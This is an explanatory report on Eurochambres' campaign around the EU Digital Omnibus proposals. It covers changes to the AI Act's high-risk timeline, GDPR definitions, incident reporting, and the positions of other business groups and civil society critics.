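# Eurochambres' campaign for deeper cuts in the EU Digital Omnibus

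## Eurochambres, the AI Act and the Commission's proposal

The Digital Omnibus is a pair of amending regulations that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025. An omnibus bill changes several laws at once. The AI Omnibus, COM(2025) 836, would postpone and lighten parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Data Omnibus, COM(2025) 837, would amend EU law on data, privacy and cybersecurity. To become law, each needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Eurochambres, the European association of chambers of commerce and industry, backed the package and pressed lawmakers to go further. Consumer, privacy and civil society groups called it deregulation.

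### Who Eurochambres speaks for

Eurochambres was founded in 1958 in response to the creation of the European Economic Community. Its 45 members are 43 national chamber associations and two transnational bodies, according to RCCI's *EUROCHAMBRES*, a profile by a Bulgarian chamber, with some 1,700 regional and local chambers below them. In a note for a Commission tax forum, Eurochambres (2024) said it represents more than 20 million businesses with over 120 million employees. More than 93% of these businesses are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).

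Those figures measure the size of the chamber system, not support for a given position. A retailer in Stuttgart belongs to its local chamber, the chamber belongs to the German umbrella body DIHK, and DIHK belongs to Eurochambres. German law requires most businesses to join a chamber. According to DIHK's *Eurochambres*, German positions enter Eurochambres through committees and governing bodies. A paper that DIHK publishes under its own name therefore represents DIHK's position, even if Eurochambres later takes a similar one.

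Vladimír Dlouhý, a Czech economist and former economy minister who had also headed the Czech Chamber of Commerce, was president of Eurochambres during the campaign. He took over in March 2023, when Luc Frieden resigned to lead his party into Luxembourg's election, according to the Malta Chamber's *Vladimír Dlouhý is the new President of Eurochambres* (2023). The members later confirmed him for 2026–2027, and his stated aims included cutting administrative hurdles, according to *Eurochambres Michl Ebner als Vizepräsident bestätigt*, a report on the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. Ben Butters was chief executive. Both men were working on simplification well before the digital package. An agenda from the business association SME Europe (2025) lists Dlouhý as opening and Butters as closing a February 2025 debate on an earlier omnibus.

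BusinessEurope, the main employers' lobby in Brussels, is a European social partner, so it negotiates with trade unions on behalf of employers. It has 42 member federations, according to Agence Europe's *Maciej Witucki succeeds Fredrik Persson as President of BusinessEurope* (2026). Chambers mostly leave wage bargaining to others (Austria's is an exception) and put much of their effort into services such as training, finding partners abroad and explaining single market rules to small firms. DIGITALEUROPE is a technology lobby whose board represents leading technology and industrial companies, according to *Jaromír Hanzal Re-elected to the DIGITALEUROPE Executive Board*, a notice from its Czech member, AAVIT. The typical chamber member probably buys AI rather than building it, and the AI Act treats buyers and builders differently.

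### How the high-risk rules work

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, requires disclosures for systems such as chatbots and image generators, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that many products run on. Apart from the bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, or is itself the product, counts as high-risk if the product needs an independent check before sale. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk duties if its provider concludes that it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory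 task and poses no significant risk.

Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and robustness. It must also run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the rules. The deployer, the company or authority that uses the system, has fewer obligations, including following the provider's instructions and assigning trained people to oversee the system.

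The Act states these duties in general terms. European standards bodies write harmonised standards that turn them into tests and procedures, and a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, each provider has to decide for itself how much accuracy or oversight is enough and defend that decision to a regulator.

Article 113 of the AI Act, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces, originally set staggered start dates. The bans and a duty to train staff applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The general start date was 2 August 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems would start. Annex I systems had until 2 August 2027.

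### Why the Commission reopened the Act

By the autumn of 2025, much of what companies needed to comply with the AI Act did not exist. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission pointed to missing harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. Member states were also late, it said, in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess products. The Commission argued that keeping the 2026 date would add more in costs than it would bring in benefits.

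Before making its proposal, the Commission held a call for evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025, which drew 513 responses. A separate SME panel drew 106. Niestadt (2026) summarised the replies to the call in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Several business representatives wanted a new timeline for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. SMEs asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than for changes in the law. This somewhat weakens the case of any lobby that seeks legal changes on behalf of small firms, though respondents choose whether to take part and may not be typical.

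The proposal was also part of a wider political programme. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on European competitiveness that accumulated regulation raises compliance costs and keeps firms out of markets. He called for simpler EU law, with special consideration for SMEs and medium-sized companies. The European Commission set its own target of reducing administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for SMEs, by the end of 2029, which it restated in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The Council of the European Union's *Simplification and digitalisation* (2025), a paper for the telecommunications ministers' meeting of 5 December 2025, traced the new emphasis on simplification to Draghi's report and a parallel one by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta.

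These two arguments support different remedies. Late standards are a reason to postpone deadlines while leaving the duties as they are, which Brussels calls a "stop the clock", but not to abolish a duty. To abolish duties, the Commission needed the argument about burdens. The AI Omnibus contains measures of both kinds.

### The AI Omnibus

The timing mechanism would replace the fixed start date for the high-risk duties with one that depends on a Commission decision. Once the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available, the duties would start 6 months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems. If the decision came too late or not at all, they would start on the backstop dates.

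| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after the Commission's decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Latest possible start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Longest delay | 16 months | 12 months |

If the Commission adopted its decision on 1 December 2026, Annex III duties would start on 1 June 2027, ten months later than originally scheduled, and Annex I duties on 1 December 2027, four months later. A decision would make the duties start before their backstop dates only if the Commission adopted it before 2 June 2027 for Annex III and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Otherwise, the duties would start on the backstop dates.

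The "adequate measures" may include harmonised standards, but also common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines, so the countdown to the high-risk duties could start before the standards are finished. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission proposed to clarify that if one unit is sold before then, the exemption covers all later units of the same type and model. Each month of delay would therefore allow more systems to stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

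Unless Parliament and Council adopted the bill before 2 August 2026, the AI Act's Annex III duties would start on the original date.

The substantive change that would affect the most companies concerns AI literacy. Article 4 of the Act requires every provider and deployer to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed that it and the member states should instead "encourage" companies to do so, arguing that a single duty for all kinds of firm was ineffective and burdened small ones. Training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would remain.

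The AI Omnibus would also remove the original Act's requirement that providers using the Article 6(3) exemption register their systems in an EU database. Providers would still have to write down their reasoning before a system goes on the market and show it to a national authority on request.

Small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have no more than about 750 employees, would gain several of the reliefs available to SMEs. They could use a simplified form for technical documentation, and their fines would be capped at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. According to *Digital Package*, the European Commission's Q&A on the proposals, 8,250 more companies would benefit.

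The proposal also changes the rules on data about matters such as ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law protects as special categories. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data. The Act already lets providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose where "strictly necessary". The proposal drops "strictly" and extends the permission to deployers, and to providers of all other AI systems and models. Companies could still use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they would have to keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

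From 2 August 2026 the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The proposal would also give providers until 2 February 2027 to comply for systems already on the market before that date, while newer systems would have to comply at once.

The proposal would give the Commission more power in one area, by making its AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The first category would exclude product-related systems under Annex I.

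### The Data Omnibus

The second bill affects more of everyday business, since nearly every company handles customer data. It would mainly amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act. The GDPR governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and allows a company to process it only on one of several legal grounds, such as consent. The Data Act deals largely with industrial and other non-personal data. It covers who may use the data that a connected car or machine produces, how customers can switch cloud providers, and when public authorities may demand data from companies.

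The most far-reaching amendment concerns what counts as personal data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the file to a research company, the file remains personal data for the hospital, which holds the key. If the company has no means of identifying the patients, the file would not be personal data for the company, and the GDPR would not apply to its use of the file. The European Commission presented this as codifying a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission would also gain the power to adopt implementing acts as techniques for hiding or recovering identities evolve.

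The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent on the ground of "legitimate interest", if that interest is not outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a new Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on this ground to develop and operate AI systems. People would have an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a further exception for special-category data that remains in a dataset when removing it would take disproportionate effort, provided that the developer keeps it out of the system's outputs.

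The proposal would consolidate the rules on non-personal data by merging three laws into the Data Act: the Open Data Directive, the Data Governance Act and a regulation on moving non-personal data freely within the EU. This would leave two main data laws, the Data Act and the GDPR, instead of five. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* also lists the repeal of a regulation on relations between online platforms and their business users. The proposal would also change what the rules require. Authorities could demand company data only in public emergencies, companies could refuse to disclose trade secrets where there is a substantial risk of a leak to a third country, and some smaller cloud providers would be exempt from switching rules under older contracts.

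Cookie rules would move from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR where personal data is involved, so breaches could be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Users could refuse all cookies with one click, and websites would have to respect that choice for at least six months. Users could also set their preferences once, in the browser. Consent would remain the general rule. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists four exceptions: transmitting a communication, providing a service the user has explicitly requested, compiling aggregated statistics, and security.

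The cybersecurity part of the proposal aims to reduce duplicate incident reporting. A bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on network security and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run a single entry point that passes one report to every authority entitled to it. The European Commission expected this to halve the reporting effort for most organisations. Under the GDPR, companies would also have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority of a data breach, and would have to do so only for higher-risk incidents.

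The Commission opened the Digital fitness check, a wider review of the cumulative effect of EU digital law, on the day it published the two bills. The review's consultation ran until 11 March 2026, so business groups could argue for a second round of cuts while Parliament and Council were working on the first.

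## What Eurochambres welcomed and what more it asked for

Eurochambres asked for changes to EU digital law almost a year before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. It made its requests on data protection and cyber-incident reporting in its own papers. On the AI Act, it was one of 48 associations, mostly from technology and manufacturing, that signed a March 2026 statement.

### The list of December 2024

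In December 2024 Eurochambres sent the Commission 60 proposals for cutting regulatory burdens. Its board wanted the EU to "radically simplify" its rules, according to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI) notice *Eurochambres input on most burdensome proposals for regulatory reduction*. The Slovenian chamber, GZS (2024), attached the list to a letter to two Slovenian ministers and asked them to include it in Slovenia's position in Brussels. Letters like this let Eurochambres reach the governments that vote in the Council.

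Many of the GDPR requests concerned paperwork. Article 30(5) exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process personal data, but generally only if the processing is occasional. A bakery that pays twenty people every month processes their data regularly, so it must still keep records. Eurochambres asked for a clearer definition of "occasional", wider exemptions for SMEs and binding checklists for small firms. It also wanted clearer rules on which documents a company must hand over when someone requests a copy of their data, and a threshold below which a breach of the GDPR would not lead to compensation.

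On data transfers outside the EU, Eurochambres cited a 2023 DIHK survey in which 88% of companies could not judge another country's level of data protection themselves. Eurochambres wanted the Commission to make that judgement for them and not to change it suddenly.

The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach, including weekends. Eurochambres asked lawmakers to exclude weekends and public holidays from the deadline, and to require reports only when a breach poses a high risk to the people concerned. The Commission proposed the second change in the Data Omnibus, but instead of the first it proposed a 96-hour deadline. Whether this gives a company more time than Eurochambres' version depends on the day the deadline starts to run.

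| Company discovers the breach | Current deadline (72 hours) | Eurochambres' request (72 hours, weekends excluded) | Data Omnibus (96 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | Monday, 18:00 | Wednesday, 18:00 | Tuesday, 18:00 |
| Monday, 18:00 | Thursday, 18:00 | Thursday, 18:00 | Friday, 18:00 |

Eurochambres objected that the NIS2 Directive requires three to five reports for each major cybersecurity incident, from an early warning to a final report, and wanted only two. It argued that security experts are scarce, with a shortage of 104,000 in Germany alone, and that companies should use their time to prevent and contain attacks. It also asked for a "once-only" system, in which a company reports an incident centrally and every authority concerned can read the report. The single entry point in the Data Omnibus is very close to this request, though it would not by itself reduce the number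 of stages in NIS2 reporting.

Eurochambres also wanted to raise the ceiling for SMEs from 250 employees to at least 500 or, failing that, to create a category for companies just above 250. The AI Omnibus later included relief for such companies, known as small mid-caps.

The list has no entry for the AI Act or the Data Act. Timing probably does not explain the omission, because Eurochambres included laws that did not yet apply and even bills still under negotiation. The omission suggests that chambers had more pressing complaints than the AI Act at the end of 2024, although Eurochambres described the list as incomplete.

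### Better laws instead of repairs

On 29 September 2025, while the call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus was open, Eurochambres published a scoreboard of the Commission's progress. Eurochambres found that the Commission had addressed only 13% of the 60 proposals, or about eight, according to BCCI's *Eurochambres scoreboard*. The scoreboard assessed the earlier omnibus packages, since the Commission had not yet proposed the digital one.

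Eurochambres also thought the EU should need fewer omnibus bills. According to Marchal's *Eurochambres calls for ambitious ‘roadmap’ for single market*, an Agence Europe report, it called in a paper of 20 October 2025 for better use of "Think Small First", the principle that lawmakers should design rules around what small firms can manage. It also wanted every new law to include a table of obligations, summarising who has to do what and how to comply. With such a table, a shop owner who uses AI to sort job applications could look up a deployer's duties without searching the AI Act's 113 articles. Software could compare the tables of different laws and find overlaps.

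In December, Eurochambres opposed a new law on AI at work. The European Parliament was preparing a report on the subject, and Eurochambres (2025) argued on Bluesky that the report should not call for more legislation because the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already apply. It wanted the EU to enforce existing rules instead. However, the AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring software had not yet started, and the AI Omnibus would postpone them. Three months later, Eurochambres signed a request for a rapid postponement. During the delay, job applicants and employees would have to rely mainly on the GDPR, labour law and the AI Act's bans.

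Eurochambres developed its views on lawmaking in its *Position on Better Regulation*, dated 10 February 2026. It now wanted the table of obligations to be legally binding. Lawmakers would update the table whenever they amended a bill, and should not add obligations beyond those the Commission had listed. The paper's main argument was that "prevention remains more effective than cure", because the Commission would have less to repair later if it properly examined a law's effect on SMEs before proposing it.

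The paper is about EU lawmaking in general, but several of its requests bear on the Digital Omnibus:

- Eurochambres wanted calls for evidence to run for considerably longer than four weeks. The one on the Digital Omnibus had lasted four weeks.
- It argued that SMEs should have to comply with a new law only once the authorities had made the necessary IT systems available. The Commission's case for delaying the high-risk duties until standards exist has the same logic.
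- It complained that the Commission's guidelines and FAQs are not binding and so do not give companies enough legal certainty. Yet the Commission's version of the AI Omnibus would let guidelines help to start the countdown to the high-risk duties.

Eurochambres gave a warmer welcome to the European Business Wallet, a digital tool for dealing with public authorities that the Commission proposed in the same November package. In March 2026, Eurochambres (2026) supported a "light" version that would give smaller firms the essential functions without extra technical or financial barriers. It also asked the EU to recognise chambers as key partners in introducing the wallet, and offered to help businesses sign up for it and use it. Chambers therefore had an institutional interest in the wallet, beyond their interest in simplification.

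### The joint statement of 12 March 2026

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) was addressed to members of Parliament and the Council. Eurochambres signed it, and the Slovenian, Croatian and Danish chambers also signed under their own names. Other signatories included lobbies for carmakers, machine builders, medical technology, pharmaceuticals and software. DIHK, SMEunited and BusinessEurope did not sign it.

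The signatories feared that fast negotiations would make the AI Omnibus a missed opportunity for industry. They wanted Parliament and the Council to ask the Commission for a separate bill that would only postpone the AI Act's deadlines. Their model was the 2025 sustainability omnibus, in which the Commission had used a separate bill to delay corporate reporting and due diligence duties. The Commission presented that package in February, and the Council agreed its position on 26 March. On 1 April Parliament voted to use its urgent procedure, which skips the committee stage, and on 3 April it approved the delay.

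The timing explains the request, because on 12 March 2026 companies had less than five months until the Annex III duties were due to start. A bill that only changed the dates could probably pass in time, and negotiators could then take longer over the duties themselves. If one bill covered both, the August deadline would encourage negotiators to drop anything they could not settle quickly. The European Parliament adopted the delay as part of the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

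This request is slightly at odds with Eurochambres' position a month earlier, in February, when it wanted the EU to limit urgency procedures strictly. It accepted accelerated corrections where stakeholders had already discussed the problem, provided that they stayed involved. A change of dates arguably fits this exception, because the lack of standards was well known and the duties would remain the same. But a procedure without a committee stage gives business and consumer groups little chance to take part.

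The signatories also wanted the two omnibus bills to move on more closely aligned timetables, since the AI Act interacts with the GDPR, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. For example, both bills would change the rules on using data about ethnicity or health in AI development, which affects bias testing. If one bill passed long before the other, developers would have to work under an incomplete set of rules. The signatories also asked for better alignment between the AI Act and the GDPR, especially on the use of data to develop and deploy AI, but did not say which articles of the GDPR they wanted to change.

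They supported their case with cost figures from several sources. An SME that develops a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, a figure from the Commission's original impact assessment, and up to €150,000 a year after that. A higher figure, €600,000, comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It includes compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. The signatories said this would reduce an SME's profits by 30–40%. They also put the cost of complying with regulation across the EU economy at around €500 billion a year, DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate, scaled up from a 2014 figure in the Draghi report.

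### What moving from Section A to Section B would do

The statement's most far-reaching request was to move sectors with their own product safety law from Section A to Section B of Annex I. *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, a reply to the Commission's consultation that appears in the German parliament's lobby register, had already asked for the Section A requirements to go into sectoral law, along with a delay of at least 24 months.

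Section A lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B lists laws on aircraft, cars, ships and trains. An AI safety component can count as high-risk under either section, but Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts Section B systems from nearly all the duties that normally apply to high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the Section B laws. Carmakers and train builders, whose associations signed the statement, already had this exemption for their vehicles.

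Suppose a company builds an industrial press with a camera and a self-learning system that stops the press when it detects a hand. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to check such self-learning safety functions before sale. That requirement also makes the system high-risk under the AI Act.

With machinery in Section A, the company has to meet the requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must show that the press is safe to use, including when the control system fails. Under the AI Act, it must also show, for example, that its training images are representative enough for the system to recognise hands in gloves or in poor light. It must make the system record events automatically, allow for human oversight, and run a quality management system. The Act lets the company combine much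 of this work. The assessment under machinery law also covers the AI requirements, and the company can prepare one technical file and one declaration of conformity for both laws. The signatories' complaint about a "double or even triple layer of regulation" is therefore stronger as a point about requirements than about separate inspections.

If lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, the press would still be high-risk, but the AI Act's duties for providers would no longer apply to the company. The independent body would check the press against machinery law alone. Specific requirements on training images or automatic records would apply only if machinery law already contained them or once the Commission added them. The company would deal with one set of rules and one group of authorities. The loss of protection would depend on how soon the Commission wrote the new rules and how closely it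 followed the AI Act. The signatories did not propose a deadline or a minimum standard.

The move would help companies that make regulated products, including many small machine builders that belong to chambers. It would not help a firm that buys software to screen job applicants, because that software falls under Annex III. For the many chamber members that only use AI, the postponement and the AI Omnibus's changes to staff training mattered more.

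### Cybersecurity in June 2026

Eurochambres returned to incident reporting in its *Position on the Cybersecurity Package*, dated 10 June 2026. The package was a separate set of Commission proposals to change NIS2 and the role of ENISA. Eurochambres welcomed the plan to take some smaller entities out of NIS2 and create a small mid-cap category. It opposed adding "strategic dual-use infrastructure operators" regardless of size, because thousands of companies might have to reassess whether the law covered them.

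Eurochambres now summed up its position on reporting as "one incident, one reporting logic", meaning that companies should not have to report the same attack repeatedly under different laws, and that the forms should require similar information. But it was wary of giving ENISA a larger role if this meant more reporting channels and audits in addition to those of national authorities. ENISA's single entry point in the Data Omnibus meets this concern only if it replaces national channels instead of adding another.

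The Commission also wanted information about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Eurochambres supported rapid sharing of technical details that help others defend themselves. It objected to any duty to disclose how much a victim had paid, to whom and through which channel, unless the authorities showed a clear need and a suitable legal framework existed.

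Eurochambres' comments on SMEs point to a weakness in size-based exemptions. A software firm with 30 employees may fall outside NIS2, but a hospital that buys its software may write the same requirements into the contract, so the firm has to comply to keep its customer. Eurochambres had described this "trickle-down effect" in sustainability law in its December 2024 list. It now wanted safeguards against such requirements in contracts and public procurement, and limits on "gold-plating", where national governments add duties to those in EU law.

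Eurochambres' main objection to the package, however, was to the Commission's power to designate countries and suppliers as security risks and decide which equipment companies would have to replace. Eurochambres wanted objective criteria, rights of defence and a stronger role for national authorities. In its February paper, it had likewise asked lawmakers to limit the Commission's use of delegated and implementing acts, the detailed rules the Commission adopts under existing laws. The Data Omnibus would give the Commission a new power to adopt such rules on what counts as personal data.

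### Differences among business groups

SMEunited represents crafts and small firms, a constituency similar to that of Eurochambres. Its president, Petri Salminen, welcomed the delay to the AI Act because SMEs need clear rules and suitable tools before they start work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). SMEunited wanted the dates to depend on the readiness of standards, and saw no need to reopen the GDPR completely. In December 2024, Eurochambres had also asked for changes to particular articles of the GDPR, so their positions on data protection were fairly similar.

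A month before the joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE called for "separating the clock from the content" in its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). On its own behalf, DIGITALEUROPE went further than the joint statement, asking the EU to remove the AI Act's registration requirements entirely and to include AI incidents in the single entry point. Eurochambres signed the joint statement in March, but this does not commit it to DIGITALEUROPE's additional requests.

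The clearest disagreement was over the Data Act. In its *Digital Omnibus* campaign, the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to make data sharing between businesses voluntary by default. Salminen, by contrast, credited the Act with giving SMEs access to data and said that simplification should never diminish this, EUbusiness reported. An independent repair firm that needs data from a customer's machine has good reason to side with SMEunited, while the manufacturer that holds the data may prefer DIGITALEUROPE's version. Both kinds of company belong to chambers. The joint statement did not settle Eurochambres' position, because it mentioned the Data Act only as one of the laws that interact with the AI Act.

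National chambers also lobbied on their own. In a position paper, DIHK supported the planned Digital Omnibus as an opportunity to harmonise rules, refine definitions and reduce overlaps. It asked for practical guidelines, realistic timelines and coordinated implementation across member states. In March 2026 the Spanish chamber, Cámara de Comercio de España, answered the Commission's consultation with two papers. *Consulta pública de la Comisión Europea relativa a Simplificación* (2026) covers the AI Omnibus, and the other paper covers the wider digital package.

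## Why critics call the package deregulation

Four months before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, consumer and digital rights groups asked it not to delay or reopen the AI Act. Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July. EDRi is a European network of digital rights groups. The signatories included Amnesty International and BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations.

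The signatories welcomed efforts to make EU digital law clearer and more coherent, but opposed removing protections in the name of simplification without credible evidence that this was necessary or would work. They cited the EU's first omnibus package, on sustainability, as a warning because in their view it had greatly diluted corporate sustainability law. Eurochambres later signed an industry statement that used one part of that package, the quick bill to postpone deadlines, as its model.

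According to Stieffatre's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, the Commission was denying any pause at the time. That still appeared to be its position in October, when Liberties, a network of 21 national civil liberties organisations, answered the call for evidence. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), Liberties nevertheless urged the Commission to reject a stop-the-clock "out of hand", because some business associations wanted a pause of 24 months. It argued that a delay would let companies bring more AI systems to market without the Act's checks and would penalise providers that took fundamental rights seriously. The Commission proposed the delay five weeks after the consultation closed.

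### Delay and late standards

BEUC's critique of the AI Omnibus, *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (February 2026), argued that AI already affects large numbers of consumers in areas such as credit scoring and recruitment, and that a delay would leave them without the AI Act's safeguards for longer. If a bank used scoring software to help reject a loan application in early 2027, the applicant could rely on the GDPR but not on the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and training data. Consumers affected by some systems would lack these protections even after the delay ended, because of the exemption for models already on sale.

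BEUC overstated one part of its case when it objected to a "suspension" of the labelling rules for generative AI. The Commission had proposed only a six-month grace period for machine-readable marking, and only for systems already on the market.

The critics also blamed industry for the lack of standards, which was meant to justify the delay. In July 2025 the signatories of the EDRi letter wrote that companies calling for a pause were mainly responsible for holding up the standards. Liberties and BEUC later repeated the charge. The evidence is thin. The letter cited research on industry's influence over standards, not on delays, and BEUC's source was the letter, which it had signed. Even if the charge is correct, it applies to companies that help write standards. A small software firm that had no part in that work would still have to comply without the standards.

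If lawmakers did postpone the duties, BEUC wanted the extension to be unconditional, strictly time-limited and non-renewable. That would rule out the Commission's mechanism, in which the start date depends on a later decision.

The EU's data protection authorities were less critical. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the AI Omnibus, EDPB and EDPS (2026) expressed concern about the delay but did not reject it outright. They asked lawmakers to keep it as short as possible and to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. They supported the bill's general aim, simpler procedures for SMEs, and EU-level regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision.

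### Registration, training and sensitive data

The authorities were firmer about the registration duty, advising lawmakers not to delete it, because that would end the duty rather than delay it.

Suppose a company sells software that puts job applicants' CVs into a standard format. It concludes that this is a narrow procedural task, so the high-risk duties do not apply. Under the original Act, the company would have to register the system in the EU database and give its reasons there. If the software also ranked the candidates, the exemption would not apply, and outsiders who read the entry could notice the mistake. Under the AI Omnibus, only an authority could ask to see the company's reasoning, and it is unlikely to ask about a system it does not know exists.

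BEUC argued that without registration nobody could monitor how often companies use the exemption, in which sectors, or whether they misuse it. It also argued that the change would save providers little, because they must write down their reasoning anyway and entering it in a database costs little. The EDPB and EDPS said the change would encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny.

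On AI literacy, BEUC distinguished a duty to "ensure" that staff understand AI from a policy of encouraging it. A regulator can enforce the duty, and an injured consumer may be able to cite it in a claim for compensation. BEUC argued that the lack of enforcement cases did not justify a change, because many national authorities were still being set up. Under the AI Omnibus, an employer using recruitment software would also lose the general literacy duty at once, while the specific training duties for users of high-risk systems might not start until December 2027. The EDPB and EDPS wanted any new task for governments to complement the companies' duty, not replace it.

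The dispute over sensitive data is less one-sided, because both sides want to reduce discrimination. BEUC feared that companies would decide for themselves when they needed data on ethnicity or health, and would then be tempted to use it for other purposes, such as training. It argued that developers can find bias by other means, but the example it cited is a paper on algorithmic trading, which has little bearing on whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Measuring that directly requires some information about ethnicity. The EDPB and EDPS proposed a compromise in which companies could use such data outside high-risk systems, but only where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm.

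BEUC saw advantages in the bill's stronger AI Office, if it got enough staff and money. It was more worried about a new route for information requests. An equality body investigating a hiring tool might have to go through a market surveillance authority instead of asking the provider directly, which could slow cross-border cases. The EDPB and EDPS supported a central contact point, but wanted the surveillance authorities to act only as an administrative channel.

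### When data stops being personal

noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the Data Omnibus the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years. Its main target in *Digital Omnibus: EU Commission wants to wreck core GDPR principles* (2025) was the new definition of personal data. The GDPR protects only personal data, so a narrower definition weakens every right in the regulation at once.

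Suppose a pharmacy chain gives an analytics company its customers' purchase histories, with a random number in place of each name. The pharmacy would still have to follow the GDPR. But if the analytics company could not reasonably identify anyone, it could store and analyse the file without a legal ground, and customer 48213, who buys insulin every month, could not demand a copy of the data or its deletion from the company.

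noyb argued that data brokers and advertisers, which often work with random identifiers, would largely escape the GDPR in this way. It called the definition "subjective", because the same data would be personal or not depending on who holds it, and claimed that a company's own intentions would decide the matter. That goes too far: the proposed test concerns the means a company is reasonably likely to use, which a regulator can investigate. But the investigation would take time, and the person concerned would often not know the result.

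EDRi's *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) cites Google's Street View cars, which collected fragments of emails from open Wi-Fi networks. Google at first described the data as anonymous technical information, but investigators found messages from identifiable people. The case shows how a company can misjudge or misdescribe its data, but it is a weaker example of what the new definition of personal data would permit, since Google probably had the means to identify some of the writers.

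The Commission presented the definition as codifying the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, an analysis on the site of a privacy professionals' association, agrees as far as the first new sentence is concerned. Under that sentence, data that one organisation can link to a person need not be personal for every other organisation. The analysis argues that the Court had taken this approach for years and that many regulators and lower courts had ignored it. noyb (2025), which analysed a leaked draft, called this part an expansive reading of the case law but considered other parts clearly contrary to it.

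The legal dispute is sharpest over data that one organisation passes to another. Suppose the analytics company gives its file to an advertising firm that can match number 48213 to a name. Under the Commission's text, the file would become personal data only for the advertising firm. But the EDPB and EDPS pointed out in their *Joint Opinion 2/2026* that the Court had held such data to be indirectly personal for the organisation that makes it available, too. They "strongly" urged lawmakers to reject the new definition and warned that companies might outsource the ability to identify people just to avoid the GDPR.

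BusinessEurope, the employers' lobby, defended the definition in an open letter, *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity* (2026). It asked how a company could be certain of its position if any hypothetical third party's ability to identify someone counted. That is a fair objection to an absolute standard, but it does not address the authorities' point about an actual recipient. BusinessEurope also gave the example of a bookshop that personalises its marketing, but a bookshop that sends offers to named customers can identify them, so it would gain nothing from the new definition.

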